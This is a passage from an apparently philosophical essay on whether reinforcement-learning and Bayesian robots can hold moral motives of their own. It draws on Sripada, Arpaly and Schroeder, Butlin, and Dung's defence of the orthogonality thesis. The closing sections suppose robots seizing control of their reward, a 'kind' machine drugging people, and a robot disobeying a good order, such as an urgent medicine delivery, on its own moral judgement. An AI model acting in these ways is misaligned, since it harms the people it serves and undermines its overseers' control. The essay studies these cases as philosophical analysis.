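Requiring that the motive be the agent's own raises the question of responsibility. In slides for a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no reinforcement-learning agent is truly responsible for what it does.

Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. The agent can choose grapes only by mistake or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bad reward function can do good only through error or ignorance. Learning can't correct this, because the reward function is the standard by which the agent learns. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't to blame for its bad actions.

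Making an agent's world larger doesn't give the agent moral motivation of its own, and adding randomness only makes its behaviour less predictable. Giving it a higher-order reward function for choosing among reward functions raises the same problem for the higher-order function. Telling the agent to do whatever morality requires, and equipping it to reason about what that is, doesn't help either. An agent whose goal is to serve its own selfish interests could work out just as skilfully that deceiving people is wrong, and that conclusion wouldn't motivate it.

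Sripada also considers a reply based on Bayesian learning. With enough evidence, a Bayesian who gives no hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1 will reach the correct beliefs from any starting point, so perhaps an agent could reach the correct aims from any starting reward. Sripada answers that the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence never changes that rule. The prior corresponds instead to the agent's first estimates of how valuable its actions are, which experience does correct.

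The comparison is too favorable to Bayesian agents, because an agent with a dogmatic prior can keep a false belief forever without giving it a probability of 1. The comparison holds in part for a robot with a prior over values, which might at first believe the short route is harmless and later come to avoid it knowingly and competently. But without the goal of serving the correct utility function, the robot would be like Sripada's selfish reasoner.

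None of this shows that the robot's motive is bad. An agent may be kind without deserving credit for it. Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learners, and accepts that if they are, they aren't responsible for what they do either.

### Are human motives any different?

Several philosophers think that human desire depends on reward learning. Timothy Schroeder defended the idea in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Arpaly and Schroeder later developed a version in which, according to Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward when it comes. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* describes intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act and affect feelings, attention and learning. It places these desires at the centre of good will and virtue.

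If that is right, critics can't dismiss a robot's motives just because they consist in reward. But the theory doesn't make those motives moral. The shaped robot would be averse to a street, and the reward maximiser would be averse to complaints. Anything like concern for the residents would require a reward tied to the disturbance itself, and a designer has no such signal to give.

Pober revises the theory so that desiring something means, roughly, that the reward system *predicts* it will be rewarding. A robot's desires would then depend on its learned estimates of value. These change with experience, so desires would be less fixed than Sripada's reward functions. But the robot that wrongly expects a fine would count as not wanting to take the short route, and a single trip could make it want to take that route.

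Not everyone accepts the link between desire and reward learning. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that "reward" in the ordinary sense involves deserving something or consciously working for it, so a theory of reinforcement may not explain what people mean by the word. The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't require a reward system. It holds that to desire tea is to be disposed to get oneself some. All four robots would easily have desires by that standard.

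Such agents may be able to act for reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained only on labelled examples, because their learning is sensitive to what their outputs achieve. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems which use a model of the world to plan ahead are capable of something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The Bayesian robots plan in this way, so if Butlin is right, their general design does not rule out acting for a moral reason.

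An agent's motive may be its own even though somebody else supplied it, because people don't choose their first motives either. Zeng and colleagues trace human morality back to the care that mammals give their offspring. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, whose attachment grew out of enjoying athletic skill and time with their father and friends. That attachment is still the fan's own, even though their father helped form it.

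A critic can reply that a designer can rewrite the robot's motives, whereas a father can't directly change which team his child supports. People can also come to reject what their parents taught them. These differences are real, but they concern who controls the motive now and whether the agent can revise it. A motive doesn't belong to someone else just because it came from outside the agent.

### Does intelligence bring moral motivation?

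Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If so, a designer can't reliably avoid the need for reward shaping and priors by building an agent clever enough to work out what is right, because the agent might not then do it. Dung defends the thesis against two objections in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

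One argument holds that moral thinking is part of general intelligence. Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to a situation's moral features together with its other features, so a highly capable system might be moral by default. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence could too. Dung replies that this confuses an ability with a goal. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips.

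People seem to change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But this suggestion makes it hard to explain why someone would starve for a cause. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that the goals of many AI systems are set by a process that doesn't depend on the system's own reasoning, and that people may simply be different.

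Olle Häggström raises a metaethical objection. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without some motivation to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The third assumption is a strong form of *moral internalism*. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards internalism.

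Dung grants the strong form of internalism but argues that it offers no protection. If a machine turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can deny that it ever sincerely judged killing to be wrong, as with the robot in the previous section, but this doesn't prevent the deaths. The internalist has given no reason to expect that an intelligent machine would make sincere moral judgements in the first place.

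For idealised Bayesian agents, the orthogonality thesis is close to true by construction, since a designer can replace AIXI's utility function without changing its prior or planning. For trained systems, Dung relies on the fact that reinforcement learning can make them good at maximising almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on. If it couldn't, Railton might be right about what usually happens, even though an immoral superintelligence would remain possible.

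### Why the motive matters if the conduct is good

The residents sleep equally well whichever robot takes the long route. A designer who cares only about safety could reasonably ignore moral worth and responsibility, as long as the robot kept behaving well.

The designer can check the robot's behaviour only in situations that have come up. While the telephone line works and the threats look real, all four robots in the table do the same thing. They differ when the penalty disappears, when the robot can seize control of its reward, or when the residents leave. To predict what they will do in those cases, the designer has to know what each robot is trying to achieve.

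Even a sincere motive would also fail in such situations if it were aimed at slightly the wrong thing. A machine that was kind in the sense of maximising another person's reward might find it easier to make that person want less, or to drug them, than to help them. The designer would need to know that the machine valued the person's real good, which is much harder to specify than their reward.

An agent that makes its own moral judgements also poses a safety risk. Sparks welcomes the prospect that it would hold itself to a standard independent of its makers' wishes. Such an agent might well refuse a wicked order, but it might also refuse a good one. If the designer sent the robot down the short route at night with urgent medicine, and the robot didn't know what was in the parcel, its concern for the residents would be a reason to disobey.
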